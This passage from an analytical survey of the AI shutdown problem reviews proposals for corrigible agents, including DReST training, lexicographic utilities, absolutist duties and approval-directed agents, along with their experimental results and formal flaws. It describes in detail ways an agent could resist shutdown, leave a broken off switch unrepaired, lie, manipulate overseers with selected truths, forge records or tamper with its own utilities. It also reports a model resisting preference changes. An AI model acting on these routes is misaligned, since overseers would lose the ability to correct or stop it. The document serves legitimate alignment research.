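Those agents learned separate behaviour for every situation in mazes they had practised on. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks instead and tested them in unfamiliar gridworlds. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. These are the average test scores over five training runs, from *Towards Shutdownable Agents*:

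| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

An agent that chose one of two lengths about 79% of the time would score a neutrality of 0.75, so these agents were some way from choosing evenly. Their higher usefulness is surprising. The agents with an ordinary reward did better in their training gridworlds, but their performance fell further in new ones.

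### Language models that can pay to keep running

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 written scenarios. In one scenario, the model analyses a dataset for an economist. It can shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with one that scores 9 or 7. A model that satisfies POST should choose at random between the 5 and the 9 and never take the 3 or the 7. The table shows results from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on 500 new scenarios with unfamiliar kinds of task.

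| Model | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.031 | 0.798 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.020 | 0.759 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.058 | 0.648 | 0.990 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.036 | 0.880 | 0.993 |

These figures come from an October 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. An earlier version reported almost perfect neutrality, above 0.99, for two smaller models. Cullen and colleagues then found that the order of the options had partly caused their language-model results, and they repeated the experiments with larger models, random option orders and time to reason before answering.

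Choosing a length at random is only a means to an end. The more important test lets the models influence when they shut down by accepting lower scores, an option they never had in training. In one scenario, a model summarising a legal case has a 65% chance of shutting down early with a summary that scores 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late with one that scores 9. It can write a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises the expected score writes it and a neutral one doesn't.

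Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST lowered the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown. The share fell in all four models, by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when influencing shutdown brought only a small gain. This is evidence that random choice in training carries over to decisions about influencing shutdown. But Neutrality would require the models never to give anything up for this. The larger fall where there was less to gain also suggests that the models were still taking the gain into account, which a neutral agent wouldn't do. The scenarios are also hypothetical, so a model's answers don't affect whether it keeps running.

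### Money pumps and resolute choice

A well-known weakness of incomplete preferences is that an agent can trade its way to an option it likes less than the one it started with. Suppose you prefer mint choc chip ice cream to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either of them. If you start with mint choc chip, you may accept a swap for pistachio, and then a swap of the pistachio for plain mint. Some researchers conclude that a capable agent would notice this risk and complete its preferences. If it did, Thornley's Second Theorem would apply to it again.

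Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. If the agent plans never to end up with plain mint after giving up mint choc chip, it will refuse to swap pistachio for plain mint, though it might have accepted that swap had it started with pistachio. Some philosophers call this irrational, because they think earlier events shouldn't affect a choice between two flavours now. Thornley answers that designers need an agent that can behave this way, whether or not philosophers call it rational.

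An agent can avoid the loss without complete preferences, so capability doesn't seem to require them, but capable agents might still develop them. The gridworld agents trained with an ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0.000, which means they always chose the same length in a given maze. The reward produced this settled choice without any money pump, and later training with such a reward could undo the effects of DReST.

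A related problem remains even if the agent's preferences over its real options are complete, because Neutrality+ violates the independence axiom. Suppose a coin is tossed. On tails, the agent shuts down late and earns 1. On heads, it has an 80% chance of shutting down early and earning 1, and a 20% chance of shutting down late and earning 6. On heads it can also resist shutdown, which raises the chance of late shutdown to 80% but reduces what it earns from late shutdown to 5.

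Once the coin has landed heads, the agent allows shutdown, because $1 + 6$ is more than $1 + 5$. Before the toss, it compares two plans. Early shutdown is worth 1 under both. The value of late shutdown is an average over the ways of reaching it:

$$\text{plan to allow: } \frac{0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 6}{0.6} \approx 1.83 \qquad \text{plan to resist: } \frac{0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 5}{0.9} \approx 2.78$$

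So before the toss, the agent would like to commit itself to resisting shutdown if the coin lands heads. Resisting only after good news makes late shutdown look more valuable, which is the same problem of managing the news that affected the 2015 correction.

Thornley thinks this will rarely matter in practice. The agent would need some way to bind itself, such as building a robot to resist on its behalf. In this example, it won't build the robot if doing so costs 0.5 or more in every outcome. A neutral agent also won't use extra resources to hide what it is doing, so people would probably notice and could shut it down. He adds that the commitment the agent would find most attractive is often fairly harmless, because the agent would plan to shut itself down immediately unless it got the best news.

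His reply on binding is hard to reconcile with his reply on money pumps. An agent that can make a plan and stick to it doesn't need a robot, because it can decide before the toss to resist on heads and then do so. Designers would want a much narrower habit, such as refusing any swap that leaves the agent with something worse than what it has already given up. That would block the ice-cream trades without committing the agent to resist. Training an agent to be resolute only in this way is harder than training it to stick to its plans.

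### Small chances of surviving

An agent can also learn something about its situation from whether it is shut down. Suppose a paperclip-making agent would make 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one if it allows shutdown. If it resists, it would make none in a short run, but it would take surviving into a long run as evidence that it is powerful enough to make 10. Under Neutrality+, the agent compares the totals, 4 and 10, and resists.

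Thornley points out that surviving after very little effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token attempt, which might raise its chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects such evidence to matter less as the agent learns how powerful it is. Both points are reasonable, and they make successful resistance unlikely, but the agent still has a reason to resist.

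Hudson raises a concern about agents that have a small chance of outlasting a shutdown command. Suppose people have ordered an agent to shut down, and it estimates a one in a thousand chance that it will run for longer. It can do something useful now, worth 1 whatever happens, or make preparations worth 3 if it keeps running and nothing otherwise. The preparations have an expected value of 0.003. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, however, the preparations score 3 and the useful action scores $1 + 1 = 2$, so the agent prepares for a future it will almost certainly not have. If preparing means storing resources or leaving copies of its work where people can't reach them, it could do some of the same harm as resisting shutdown.

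Designers could give long runs less weight, but that would make the agent short-sighted even before anyone ordered it to stop. They could also have separate software turn the agent off as soon as the signal arrives, which leaves it no time to prepare. They may need such software anyway, because if the signal determines the length of a history, obeying the signal and ignoring it give histories of the same length, and the agent can prefer to keep working.

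### The cost in performance

In the worked case, leaving the button alone had an expected utility of 6.5, compared with 8.3 for preventing a press. If $U_N$ is right and a longer run would be better for people, they lose 1.8 in expected utility, which is the safety tax.

The tax can be much larger. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn a user 1 dollar legally or steal 2 dollars. The legal work leads to early shutdown 1% of the time and the theft 99% of the time. If the agent keeps running, it will earn another 100 dollars. On average, working brings in 100 dollars and stealing brings in 3. The neutral agent steals, because theft brings in more both if it is shut down early (2 dollars rather than 1) and if it keeps running (102 rather than 101).

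Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you will be better off if you kept the money. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers comparisons of this kind by saying that the tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather stay out of jail, while the neutral agent has no preference for a longer history and so makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but the user, who does care about the other 100 dollars, still loses them.

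Thorstad's own example is a gridworld with two coins. The game lasts two steps, which is long enough to collect one coin, but pressing a button adds three steps, which allows the agent to collect both. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because each run is compared only with others of the same length. If each coin is worth 1, the ordinary agent collects 2 and the neutral agent averages 1.5. Thorstad notes that designers of such a gridworld can make this loss arbitrarily large by adding coins that only a long run can reach. With two lengths, however, the neutral agent always averages at least half of what the ordinary agent collects.

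Cullen and colleagues define usefulness this way because rewarding the total number of coins would teach agents to prefer long runs. But under this definition, high usefulness scores can't show that the tax is low. The finding that DReST agents learn almost as quickly as ordinary ones doesn't show this either, because it concerns how well they perform in runs of a given length.

Thorstad's example also applies most directly to training, where the agent's choice determines the history's length. In deployment, an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ wouldn't choose at random. It wouldn't give up anything to avoid shutdown, and it would take risks like the theft. Thornley accepts that such agents will be reckless in this sense, but replies that they still let people shut them down, and that people can then retrain them to count theft as a loss. If the stolen 2 dollars become worth 0 to the agent,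 it prefers to work. This is a good answer for mistakes that people can notice and survive, but it helps less if the reckless act does irreversible damage before anyone shuts the agent down, because the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it.

Thorstad concludes that whether the tax is worth paying depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training.

### Goals, honesty, repair and successors

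Thornley restricts his proposal to shutdown, which he distinguishes from the wider ideal of Soares and colleagues. People can change the agent's goal by shutting it down and then retraining it, but the proposal doesn't make the agent accept a new goal while it is running. If two histories end at the same time and someone rewrites the agent's goal halfway through one of them, the agent is free to prefer the other. If the agent also cares about what happens after it shuts down, it has a reason to hide faults that would lead people to retrain it.

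POST doesn't require honesty either. A neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to stay on by deceiving people. But if lying about its work gets it a better outcome without changing when it shuts down, then lying is better for every history length, and Neutrality requires the agent to lie unless its other preferences count against lying.

The agent fails more clearly when the shutdown button needs repair. Suppose the wire to the button has corroded, and fixing it would take one unit of work. The repair makes early shutdown more likely and leaves the agent worse off in every run, so the agent leaves the wire alone for the same reason that it doesn't cut a working one. It might also build a paperclip factory on top of the button because the site is convenient. Thornley proposes installing several separate shutdown mechanisms, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident.

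He is more optimistic about successors. The easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and exact copies would be neutral too. To build a capable successor that isn't neutral, the agent would probably have to run its own training process, which people could watch for. It would also risk creating something that didn't share its goals. These obstacles are practical, but POST itself gives the agent no reason to prefer successors that people can stop. In the earlier construction example, machines that stop on command were worth 99 and machines that don't were worth 100, so a neutral agent with those values would build the second kind. If the agent cares about what its machines do after it has shut down, their ability to keep working is another advantage, even in its shortest runs.

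## Ranking deference above the task

Thornley's neutral agent builds machines that nobody can stop if they do slightly more work than machines people can stop, because nothing ranks above work in its preferences. Designers could instead rank safety above work, so that the agent compares its options on safety first and considers work only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries sort words by first letter and use later letters only to break ties.

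### Five utilities

Nayebi applies this idea to a version of the off-switch game in which the agent can also send messages. The agent has five separate utilities, in this order of priority:

1. Deference: the agent gets 1 for proposing an action and waiting for the human's answer, and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses the amount by which its move changes the probability that the off switch works.
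3. Truthfulness: it gets 1 if every statement it makes is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: it loses the average amount by which its move changes a range of other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact. This adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't see everything.
5. Task: it gets the ordinary value of its work, which lies between $-B$ and $B$.

This formula penalizes any change in switch access, including an improvement. An agent that fixed a corroded wire to the off switch would lose as much as one that cut a working wire. It also has no incentive to report the fault, because an agent that says nothing gets the full truthfulness score.

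The agent maximises the weighted sum $U_A = \alpha_1 U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5 U_5$. The weights have to fall from each utility to the next, with gaps that satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $|c|$ is the smallest caution penalty above zero. If $B$ is 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 will do. Acting without asking then lowers the agent's total by 68, since the deference score drops from 1 to −1. The most it could gain in return is 44 from truthfulness, 21 from caution and 2 from the task, which adds up to 67.

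Nayebi's Theorem 1 states that with such weights, every optimal policy waits for an answer, leaves the switch working, does not lie and does not affect the caution measures. It does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds no matter how badly the human judges, whereas a confident robot in the original off-switch game bypasses a human who makes mistakes.

Part of the guarantee comes from the rules of the game, which moves straight to shutdown if the human says no, so the agent never has to decide whether to obey. The proof also assumes that some truthful message always reduces the impact to zero. If the approved action itself has side effects, there may be no such message, and the agent might prefer a truthful message that leads the human to refuse.

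### What the guarantees allow for error

A real agent would have to learn these utilities and would plan imperfectly. Theorem 2 limits the chance that such an agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \leq (\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in its total score. The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the least the agent gains by correcting each kind of failure. With the weights above, they are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the last bracket is about 11. Even with perfect planning, keeping the limit below 1% requires a total score accurate to about 0.0002.

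In Nayebi's abstract, the utilities are learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be that small in every possible history. Good average accuracy in tests doesn't establish this. Larger safety weights widen the margins, but they also magnify any error in the safety utilities.

The vigilance and caution conditions from *Human Control* require that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is acceptable on average. If both hold, the agent's expected benefit to the human can fall below zero only by an amount proportional to the error.

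An agent that acts many times might accept a lower safety score now in exchange for later gains. Theorem 3 excludes this by requiring each margin to exceed the most the agent could gain over all later rounds. Each margin must therefore exceed $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later round and $M = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$.

This is a severe requirement. Nayebi says suitable weights exist if $\gamma$ is below 1/3 at best, but his own conditions imply a lower limit. The margin for caution is smaller than $\alpha_4$, while $M$ is larger than $4\alpha_4$ because the three weights above caution's are larger still. So

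$$\alpha_4 > \Delta_3 > \frac{2M\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which holds only if $\gamma < 1/9$. Such an agent gives a reward two rounds away less than 1/81 of its present weight. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But if clipping keeps every round's total between $-K$ and $K$, correcting a failure can gain at most $2K$, and the requirement still fails once $\gamma$ reaches 1/2.

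Theorem 3 guarantees that the agent never fails in any of these ways when there are no errors. With errors, the limit on the chance of failure grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ with each round. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the game lasts ten rounds, the sum of these factors is about 1.1 billion, so the limit is uninformative unless the errors are below about a billionth.

The other multi-step guarantees are also weak. One concerns the loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds without a failure, this guarantee still allows a 96% chance that the loss exceeds 0.9. The guarantee of benefit requires the agent to achieve the highest possible task utility in every safe history, and it allows for no error.

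The agent meets the condition on successors by definition, because any new agent it creates gets the same five utilities. It is less certain to meet the condition against preventing a press. If a shut-down agent earns no deference score, as the definition suggests, a running agent has a reason to stay on and earn more. Hudson made his agent short-sighted to avoid the same incentive.

Nayebi later proposed a caution measure meant to penalise any change in the chance that people press the switch. But its formula takes the maximum over everything people might do, so it measures whether they could press the switch rather than whether they will. If an agent used true statements to talk them out of pressing it, the measure would not change.

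### Checking an agent after tampering

Someone might hack the agent and overwrite its utilities. Nayebi proves that no general method can tell, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his conditions. For any computer program, one could build an agent that idles while it runs the program and disables its off switch only if the program finishes. A method that could always tell whether such agents are safe could also tell whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Adding the results of current oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems, doesn't make a general method possible. People might still be able to verify a particular agent.

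Nayebi argues that a checker that looks only at a limited number of steps can quickly decide whether an agent is safe. The checker simulates the agent many times and estimates how often a violation occurs, and it can do this without revealing the agent's weights or its users' data.

He defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within the limit, but the test in his proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below a quarter. An agent that disabled its switch in one run out of ten would usually pass. Catching an agent that does so once in a million runs would take about a million simulations. An agent that disables its switch only after the last step would pass every time.

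In the 2026 version, Nayebi also gives the agent a reason to protect its own utilities by penalising it for changing them or their weights, or for getting people to change them. The penalty discourages the agent from removing its safeguards, but it also applies when the agent honestly reports a flaw and people correct it as a result.

### Why large weights are not a strict order

The combined utility is a single function, a weighted sum, though Nayebi calls it lexicographic. With large weights, safety always outranks the task only if every difference in safety is large enough. If task utility ranges from 0 to 1, a safety difference of 0.001 outweighs it only with a weight above 1,000, and a difference of 0.000001 only with a weight above a million. Nayebi's task utility can also be negative, so his condition on $\alpha_4$ requires twice the weight.

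Differences this small are common because the scores for switch access and caution depend on probabilities. A move that gives the switch a one in a million chance of breaking lowers the switch access score by a millionth. Multiplied by the weight of 23 in the example, this is a loss of 0.000023, which almost any progress on the task would outweigh.

Nayebi suggests rounding caution penalties up to a fixed step. If the step is 0.1, a weight of 21 is enough for the penalty to outweigh the task, but the agent then gives up the whole task to avoid an impact of a millionth. He also suggests ignoring impacts below some tolerance. Impacts just above the tolerance then get only a tiny penalty, so the task can outweigh it again.

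The weighted sum also appears to conflict with Nayebi's Proposition 1, under which no single reward function can meet all five shutdown conditions in every world of a certain kind. The proposition applies to his agent because the agent maximises a discounted sum of one number per round. He answers that the gaps between the weights avoid the problem by making the safety utilities dominate.

But the proof of Proposition 1 requires only an action that replaces all later rewards with a sufficiently large constant, however designers construct the reward. An agent with five weighted utilities would also have an incentive to take that action. The proposition doesn't apply to his positive theorems because they assume that the five utilities determine the reward in every round. Nor would it apply to an agent that compared five separate scores in strict order, but that agent would have the same incentive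 to tamper with its deference score if it could.

Ranking deference strictly above the task violates the continuity axiom. Let A be a broken off switch, B a working switch with the task undone, and C a working switch with the task done. Continuity requires some lottery between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any lottery with some chance of A is worse than B, because it makes a working switch less likely, and a lottery with no chance of A is just C, which is better than B. So no single utility function can represent these preferences.

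Giving up continuity lets tiny differences in safety override the task. Suppose one plan completes the task and keeps the switch working with probability 0.9999990, while another achieves nothing and keeps it working with probability 0.9999991. The agent picks the second plan, even if the task is curing cancer. Two plans will rarely have exactly the same effect on safety, so the task would almost never affect the choice. An agent that maximised the reliability of shutdown would also keep using resources for tiny improvements. Nayebi's switch-access score avoids that incentive by penalising changes instead of rewarding reliability, but under a strict order even a tiny change would still outweigh the task.

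### The case for an infinite priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that a finite bonus for obedience can't guarantee that a robot will obey. In its model, a robot gets the bonus for following the current instruction, whether that is to shut down or to stay on, plus the value of its tasks. Suppose each task is worth 1 and the bonus is 2. The robot won't defy a shutdown instruction to finish one task, but it will to finish three. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to make the robot disobey.

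An infinite bonus for obedience would always be enough, but the robot could then not rank good work above bad, since infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 1. The paper therefore replaces the sum with a pair of scores, obedience and task value, and compares them in that order. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because no number of gains in task value adds up to a gain in obedience. The argument assumes that the total value of the tasks has no limit. If designers capped the total at 10, a bonus of 11 would be enough in this model.

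The paper also argues against learning the bonus from people's choices. If the data leaves out what people had told the robot to do, the robot learns a general preference for or against shutdown, depending on which choice is more common. It might then try to cause or prevent a press. Designers should instead build in the priority of obedience and use the data only to learn how people value the tasks.

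In this model, the robot knows for certain whether it is obeying. Ranking other duties above the task is harder. A robot that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to drive to get coffee, because every drive carries some risk of killing someone. The paper considers shutdown more manageable because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as they do by keeping a pilot on an aircraft that has an autopilot. But an actual shutdown attempt can fail, so small probabilities matter there too.

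The model also assumes the robot can't influence which instruction it receives. Obeying "shut down" and obeying "stay on" earn the same top score, so the robot's highest aim gives it no reason to prefer either instruction. Its preference then depends on the task, so a robot that gets more done by staying on has a reason to talk people out of shutting it down. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out time and that an agent might give something up now to manipulate the button later.

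### Duties without exceptions

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) takes the ranking from moral theories that forbid some acts no matter how much good they would do. He argues that such prohibitions are useful even if those theories are wrong. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people, it might be right, but its goals are much more likely to be faulty. The same reasoning supports a ban on disabling the shutdown button, since an AI whose goals favor disabling it probably needs those goals corrected.

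Barrington's agent has a duty not to interfere with the button and a duty to comply when someone presses it. It would prefer that nobody press the button, but it ranks both duties above that preference. Designers therefore don't have to balance two utility functions to make it indifferent to a press.

Barrington rounds the expected seriousness of the agent's violations so that the agent can take ordinary risks. Suppose each death counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. A drive with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone rounds to zero, so the agent may go if the trip is worthwhile. The same chance of killing a billion people comes to −1,000, so it remains prohibited. A rule that ignored all one-in-a-million chances would treat the two cases alike.

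Rounding lets small risks add up. If breaking the button also counts as −1, a 4% risk of breaking it rounds to zero. An agent that took twenty such risks would have about a 56% chance of breaking the button. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent uses up its allowance, so the agent must keep track of the risks it has already taken.

Rounding also violates the independence axiom. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver with one loaded chamber at Amber. He has a duty not to kill, but no duty to save lives. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing would kill Amber, and not firing would lead to many other deaths. If it isn't, firing would only frighten her.

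Ronnie must not fire if he knows the chamber is loaded, and has no reason to fire if he knows it is empty. But if he doesn't know, the 1% risk rounds to zero, and he should fire to avoid the chance of many deaths. Barrington thinks this is reasonable by an absolutist's standards. But it gives Ronnie a reason not to look in the chamber, which is a problem for corrigibility. An agent with the same attitude could have a reason not to check whether its next step will break the shutdown button, since finding out might oblige it to stop.

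### Loopholes and penalties

Barrington concedes that his agent will look for loopholes in its duties. For example, an AI that must not kill people might make them so miserable that they kill themselves. Designers would have to specify each duty precisely and make sure training instils it. In his view, this reduces corrigibility to the more general task of alignment.

Barrington also considers dividing the AI into a part that proposes plans and a part that vetoes unacceptable ones. The proposing part would learn which plans the other vetoes, and he expects it to stop valuing the vetoed plans. But the same training would reward it for finding harmful plans that the veto misses.

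Soares and colleagues objected to penalties for the same reason, since a penalty for deception encourages an agent to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They warned against building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". Barrington's agent seems to fit that description, because it prefers that nobody press its button.

With a penalty, a large enough gain on the task can justify a loss on a higher aim. Strict priority prevents this, but it doesn't help with behaviour that the definition of the higher aim leaves out. An agent that ranks honesty above everything else still has a reason to look for forms of dishonesty that its definition of honesty doesn't cover.

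The last step of Nayebi's single-step proof includes a search of this kind. Once the agent has satisfied the four safety utilities, it chooses the truthful message $m$ that maximises the expected value of the task. If the action is worth $u_a$ and shutdown is worth $u_o$, and both values are known, this is

$$\Pr(\text{yes} \mid m)\,u_a + \Pr(\text{no} \mid m)\,u_o.$$

Suppose the task utility assigns 1 to the action and 0 to shutdown. A full account of the action would get approval 30% of the time, and a selection of true facts would get it 80%. The full account therefore scores 0.3 and the selection 0.8, so the agent sends the selection if both have the same impact. If the task utility is wrong, the agent is persuading people to approve something they ought to refuse.

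Nayebi replies that the caution utility blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. This works when the caution measures detect the harm, so designers would have to choose measures that catch harms the task utility misses.

The more finely designers grade the aims ranked above the task, the less room the agent has to choose among plans based on the task. If deference is graded only as asking or not asking, many plans tie, and the agent picks the one that does most for the task, even if it exploits a gap in the definition of deference. If the highest aim is instead the exact probability that people can still stop the agent, the agent has a reason to close such gaps, but plans rarely tie, so the task rarely affects the choice. Rounding that probability leaves the agent free to do useful work, but it also lets the agent accept any loss of control small enough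 to round to zero.

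## Preferences about conduct rather than outcomes

Barrington's duties concern what an agent does, whatever its actions lead to. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that preferences purely about future states of the world conflict with corrigibility. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), he argues that a corrigible agent needs some preferences about its own conduct.

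An agent with preferences about outcomes compares its options by the state of the world after it has finished acting, usually long after. If it wants people to be in control a century from now, its best plan may be to lock them up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and hand that power to them at the end. An agent that wants people to remain in control throughout would reject this plan.

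One reader objected that the future contains records of the past, so an agent could care about a logbook showing that people had stayed in control. Byrnes replied that the agent would then have a reason to forge the logbook. If nobody could forge it, the logbook would only be a roundabout way of giving the agent a preference about the whole history.

Byrnes first described earlier research as a search for a utility function over future states, then added a correction after a commenter pointed out that the 2015 shutdown model already scores whole histories. Scoring histories isn't enough by itself to make an agent corrigible, since neither of that model's utility functions, $U_N$ and $U_S$, has to give any weight to whether people stay in charge.

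### A paperclip maker with a second criterion

Byrnes sketches an agent that considers whole plans and scores each one on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control". The agent combines the two scores, here by averaging them, and picks a plan that does well on both.

| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Average |
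|---|---|---|---|
| Run a factory as its owners direct | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Disable the off switch, then expand | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Lock people up, expand, free them in a century | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Delete the second criterion, then expand | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The agent running the factory could make more paperclips if it deleted its control criterion, but it uses both criteria to decide whether to do so, and the deletion scores 0 on control. A maximiser protects its goal for the same reason, but this agent's goal includes people's ability to correct it. Building a successor that ignores people would also score badly, while repairing a broken off switch would score well.

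This depends on the weights. If control counts for only 10% of the total, running the factory scores $0.9 \cdot 6 + 0.1 \cdot 10 = 6.4$, deleting the criterion scores $0.9 \cdot 9 = 8.1$ and locking people up scores $0.9 \cdot 10 = 9$. The agent therefore locks people up, and if it couldn't do that, it would delete the criterion. Harms made the same objection to mixing correctability with other goals.

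Equal weights don't rule out smaller losses of control. Suppose the agent could persuade the owners to approve a much larger factory by telling them only selected true facts, and this plan scores 9 for paperclips and 7.5 for control. Its average of 8.25 is higher than the average for running the factory as directed. Its score is also higher if the agent multiplies the two numbers, at 67.5 compared with 60. Requiring at least 8 for control would exclude this plan, but the agent would then look for the form of persuasion that produces the most paperclips while still meeting that requirement.

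Byrnes leaves open how to combine the preferences, suggesting a weighted average "or something more complicated". A commenter asked whether a weight large enough to keep the agent safe would make the agent useless. The commenter also worried that the agent might take many steps that each seemed harmless but together left people powerless.

The second criterion also has to describe a connection between what people want and what the agent does. Suppose an agent prefers runs in which nobody presses the off switch to runs in which somebody presses it and the agent turns off, and likes runs in which it ignores the press least. This agent obeys a press, but it also has a reason to talk people out of pressing. Another commenter argued that whether people can turn an AI off depends on what would happen if they wanted to, which no single history shows. Byrnes answered that his concept would involve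 causes and counterfactuals, but he doesn't spell it out.

### Choosing each action for approval

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed an agent that doesn't score results separately. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly its principal would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. He calls agents of this kind "act-based" because they choose each act based on what the principal wants now instead of pursuing a long-term goal of their own.

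Results still matter, but only through the principal's judgement. She approves of ordering wire because she expects it to become paperclips. She would disapprove of the agent disabling its off switch, so the agent leaves the switch alone, however many paperclips that loses. She would also rate any attempt by the agent to rewrite its own code.

Suppose an overseer tells the agent to shut down, and would rate obeying at 10 and refusing at 0. If the agent refused, it could complete five more tasks that she would rate at 10 each. An agent that maximised its total approval over time would refuse, because refusing would earn 50 and obeying only 10. The approval-directed agent compares only the ratings of its present options, 10 and 0, so it shuts down. Like Hudson's transformed agent, it ignores future rewards but can still carry out a long plan.

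In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith recommends a similar test for AIs that follow instructions. Before acting, the AI checks whether the action follows its instructions and rejects it if not, even when obeying now means it will stop obeying later, for example because it will be shut off. Carlsmith compares the AI to a person who refuses to tell a lie even though refusing will lead them to tell five later.

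An approval-directed agent is only as safe as the ratings it predicts. The principal may approve of something whose effects she doesn't understand. The agent will also make errors in predicting her approval, and if it always takes the action it rates highest, it will tend to choose actions it has overrated. Carlsmith draws a related distinction between recognising cats in unfamiliar pictures and producing the most cat-like picture possible, which probably requires a more accurate concept of a cat. He points out that an honest person checks that an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

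Using approval as a filter this way would rely less on the estimates, but the agent would need some other way to rank the actions that pass. Long-term goals also return if the principal asks for them. An AI told to make as much money as possible over ten years has to plan for that, and Carlsmith accepts that any limits on its conduct will then get in its way.

### Why correction might be "anti-natural"

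In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restated the opposing case in online material reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, claiming that corrigibility works against the abilities that make an agent good at solving problems in general.

Suppose an agent has to finish a report by Friday. When a database goes down, it finds a backup, and when a colleague is away, it finds someone else who knows the answer. If its programmers then schedule a shutdown for Thursday, the same kind of search will find ways to postpone it. Designers can try to make an exception so that the agent stops working around obstacles when people are trying to correct it. The institute expects such an exception to be much more fragile than a consistent set of dispositions. It thinks that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably spoil at least one of those properties.

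Part of the evidence comes from toy models. The institute argues that if there were a natural design for an agent that lets people fix its mistakes, researchers might hope to find a simple mathematical version of it. Mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, attended the institute's workshops on the shutdown problem, but nobody found a good solution. The institute acknowledges that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory.

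The institute now regrets presenting the problem as a choice between working and shutting down. It sees a button press as further evidence of what people want. The task is then to design an agent that learns its preferences from such evidence without undermining the learning process. An agent might delete the part of itself that does the learning, or manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy. It might also run into the problem of fully updated deference and ignore people who say the learning has gone wrong.

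The same material cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed, a result it describes as one informed people had predicted for years. A commenter replies below it that a follow-up study found models of roughly equal capability that didn't resist. That counts against the idea that resistance simply comes with intelligence. Another commenter answers that models may recognise such tests and adjust their behaviour, in which case neither result shows much about how they would act elsewhere.

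### Whether capable agents must care only about outcomes

Byrnes returned to the question in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He expects very advanced AI to have some preferences about distant outcomes, because an agent achieves ambitious things by wanting them to happen. He disputes the view that these must be its only preferences, and answers three arguments for it.

One argument is that agents that care only about outcomes will outcompete the rest. Byrnes replies that an AI could care about outcomes enough to prevent rivals from appearing while also caring about other things. His example is an AI equivalent to a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who, like everyone, also had preferences about things other than outcomes. This reply depends on Byrnes's expectation that a single AI will come to dominate. If many AIs competed for years, even a small disadvantage could matter.

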